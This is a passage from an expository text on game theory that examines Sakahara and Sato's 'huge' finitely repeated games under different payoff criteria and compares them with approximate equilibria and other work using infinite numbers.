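Sakahara and Sato illustrate the two kinds of sum with two single-person decision problems. In one, an investor can pay 1 at every stage. Paying every time brings a net gain of τ, but missing even one payment loses everything already paid. In a single stage, it is better not to invest. Under the simple sum, an investor who has always paid so far keeps paying, because the alternatives are worth 0 or less. The result about repeating the stage solution does not cover this problem, because missing a payment improves one stage but makes the whole history worse, which violates weak separability.

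With discounting, the investor never pays, because the gain comes so many stages later that its discounted value is negligible next to the early costs. The same happens with ordinary numbers. If δ = 0.99, a return of 10,000 after 10,000 stages is worth about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ at the start, while a cost of 1 at each stage adds up to about 100 after discounting.

In the other problem, a person decides at every stage whether to eat something that gives 1 unit of pleasure and causes 2 units of harm after a huge delay. Under the simple sum, the person avoids the food as long as a huge number of stages remains, and eats it when only finitely many remain, because they will die before the harm appears. With discounting, they always eat it. The plan under the simple sum has no first stage of eating, because if k is finite, so is k + 1, and someone who eats with k stages left should already have eaten at the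 stage before.

An ordinary model leads to nearly the same advice, but with a definite date. If the harm takes 10,000 days to appear, a person who adds up payoffs eats only in the last 10,000 days. A person who discounts by 0.999 per day counts the 2 units of harm as about 0.00009 and always eats. The two people differ because they use different criteria, so the difference does not require huge numbers. Alternative set theory adds the vague boundary, which may be a realistic way to describe someone who thinks they still have plenty of time.

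### Overtaking and strategies with a vague boundary

Under the simple sum, a player is indifferent between receiving 1 at every stage and receiving 2 at every stage, since both totals are ∞. Under overtaking, the player adds up the stage-by-stage differences. The difference is −1 at all τ stages, so the player prefers 2. Subtracting 4 from every payoff doesn't change this preference, because the 4s cancel out in the differences. The overtaking criterion satisfies strict separability and huge transitivity.

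Sakahara and Sato conclude that if the stage game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, repeating it is the only equilibrium of a huge game under overtaking. But overtaking allows cooperation in endless game A. The results differ because a huge game has a last stage, where players who use this criterion notice a gain of 1. Sakahara and Sato describe such players as too greedy to overlook even tiny losses.

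Their proof works back from the last stage, one stage at a time, through a huge number of stages. In Vopěnka's theory, such an induction is valid only for exactly defined properties, but the players' strategies may be vague. Suppose the players of game A follow the grim trigger at all finite stages and defect at all huge ones. A player who defects at a finite stage gains 1 but loses 2 at the next stage, which is also finite. At huge stages and after any defection, both players choose the stage equilibrium. No player can gain by deviating after any history, so this is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players cooperate at every finite stage.

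Backward induction correctly shows that both players defect at stage τ, at stage τ − 1, and so on, but it never reaches the finite stages, because the number before a huge number is also huge. There is no last cooperative stage, just as there is no single hair whose loss makes a man bald.

The uniqueness result therefore holds only if players must use exactly defined strategies. Sakahara and Sato do not impose this requirement elsewhere, since the equilibria they describe for the simple sum and the discounted sum depend on whether a stage is a finite distance from the start or the end. Imposing it would change those results little. Under the simple sum, the ordinary grim trigger supports cooperation in game A, and under discounting the players can follow the stage solution until some particular huge stage and then do as they like.

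### The limit of means and the chain store

From the bird's-eye view, a price war in one town has no noticeable effect on the chain store's average payoff. Huge transitivity fails here, because raising the payoff from 1 to 2 in one more stage never changes the average noticeably, but raising it in every stage doubles the average. So Sakahara and Sato instead prove that, in games where every stage leads to the next, repeating any Nash equilibrium of the stage game is subgame perfect in the huge game, even if that equilibrium is not subgame perfect in the stage game.

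This applies to the equilibrium in which the competitor stays out because the store would fight. Suppose all τ competitors stay out and the store plans to fight any that enters. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor loses 1 by entering. Fighting one entrant lowers the store's total payoff by 2 and its average by only 2/τ. Later competitors stay out whatever the store does, so the store would gain nothing more by not fighting. Unlike in Selten's deterrence plan, the store is willing to fight even in the last town, so the threat doesn't unravel.

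The limit of means is even more permissive in the centipede game. Sakahara and Sato show that every outcome from immediate stopping to full cooperation is an equilibrium outcome, so the criterion does not predict how long the players will cooperate. The players average 0.5 each if they stop after a quarter of the game and 2 each if they pass to the end. A player who stops slightly earlier than the equilibrium requires gains at most a few units, which disappear in the average.

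Sakahara and Sato also use this view to reinterpret randomising. In their example, two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Going together gives a payoff of 2 to the person whose favourite they hear and 1 to the other, and going separately gives 0 to both. In the randomised equilibrium, each chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3. In a huge game without randomising, the Bach lover can repeat a cycle of Bach, Bach, Stravinsky, while the Stravinsky lover chooses Bach three times and then Stravinsky six times. Over nine concerts, each pair of choices occurs in exactly the proportion expected under the randomised equilibrium, and both people average a payoff of 2/3.

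A player who noticed the pattern could do much better. The Stravinsky lover could copy the Bach lover's cycle and get 1, 1 and 2, an average of 4/3. Sakahara and Sato therefore assume that the players do not know about the cycles and cannot change their length. This assumption keeps the players from predicting each other's moves, as randomness does in the usual account, so the example renames unpredictability more than it explains it.

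### Comparison with approximate equilibrium

Many results about huge games have a counterpart for ordinary long ones, because an exactly defined property that holds for every huge number also holds for all finite numbers from some point on. The exceptions below any given huge number form an exactly defined collection, so if there are any, one of them is the largest. No exception is huge, so the largest is finite, and the property holds for every finite number beyond it.

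In game A, for example, no player can gain more than 0.01 per stage by departing from the grim trigger if T is huge, and the same is true of every ordinary T of at least 100. For the chain store's threat to fight, the same bound holds with 200 or more towns, because the store's gain is 2/T. So under the limit of means, an equilibrium of the huge game corresponds to approximate equilibria of ordinary games, with a tolerance that shrinks as the games get longer. Radner's cartels had the same structure. Under discounting, the huge game corresponds to the long truncated games with a small tolerance in the theorem of Fudenberg and Levine.

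The model has the advantage over a sequence of games with shrinking tolerances that it needs only one game and makes each player's choice exactly optimal by that player's own ranking. But it does not explain why a player should ignore a sure gain at the last stage. Approximate equilibrium makes the size of the ignored gain explicit. In the huge game the gain still exists, and the players ignore it because they divide it by τ or discount it from stage 1.

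The simple sum has no such counterpart. Sakahara and Sato explain that players who use it neglect amounts too small to notice relative to the total. But these players also neglect the difference between τ and 3τ, which is twice the smaller total, and an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance that large would exclude almost nothing. Satiation is a better justification, but a satiated player would normally stop caring at some large finite wealth, and an ordinary payoff function with an upper limit can describe that.

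### Exact infinite numbers

The paper appears to have drawn no published reply, but other authors have used infinitely large numbers in game theory. Most rely on nonstandard analysis, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s. It adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones so that ordinary theorems carry over to them. *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (2021) uses this transfer to extend Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium, to payoffs that may be infinitely large or small. The equilibrium probabilities may then be infinitely small too. Haniková notes that, to a logician, alternative set theory is also a nonstandard theory.

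*All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) replaces an interval of possible actions, rather than the length of the game, with an infinitely large finite grid. This helps when a player would like to choose a number just below r, because the grid has a largest number below r, infinitely close to it, while the real numbers do not. The paper obtains the same equilibrium payoffs from limits of ordinary finite grids and calls the two methods "two languages" for the same limit. Huge games and sequences of long games are related in a similar way.

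Fiaschi and Cococcioni (2018), in *Numerical Asymptotic Results in Game Theory Using Sergeyev's Infinity Computing*, keep infinite totals exact by using ①, which stands for the number of natural numbers and obeys the usual rules of arithmetic. Three players meet each other ① times in a prisoner's dilemma. One always defects, one follows the grim trigger, and one plays tit for tat, copying the opponent's last move. A lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Two defectors get 4 each, and two cooperators get 4 + 8.5/① each, which is only infinitesimally more than 4.

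| Player | Total against the other two |
|---|---|
| Always defects | 8① + 12 |
| Grim trigger | 8① + 3.5 |
| Tit for tat | 8① + 3.5 |

The permanent defector wins by 8.5 units. In the model of Sakahara and Sato, all three totals would be ∞ and the players would tie. Fiaschi and Cococcioni compare fixed strategies and do not look for equilibria, but their arithmetic also applies to cooperation in game A. Over ① stages, cooperating to the end is worth 3① and defecting at the last stage is worth 3① + 1. A player who keeps totals exact prefers to defect, and if the strategies are exactly defined, the full backward induction works as it does in a game of twenty stages. The additional equilibria under the simple sum therefore come from rounding payoffs, and the length of the game matters only because it makes the totals large enough to round.
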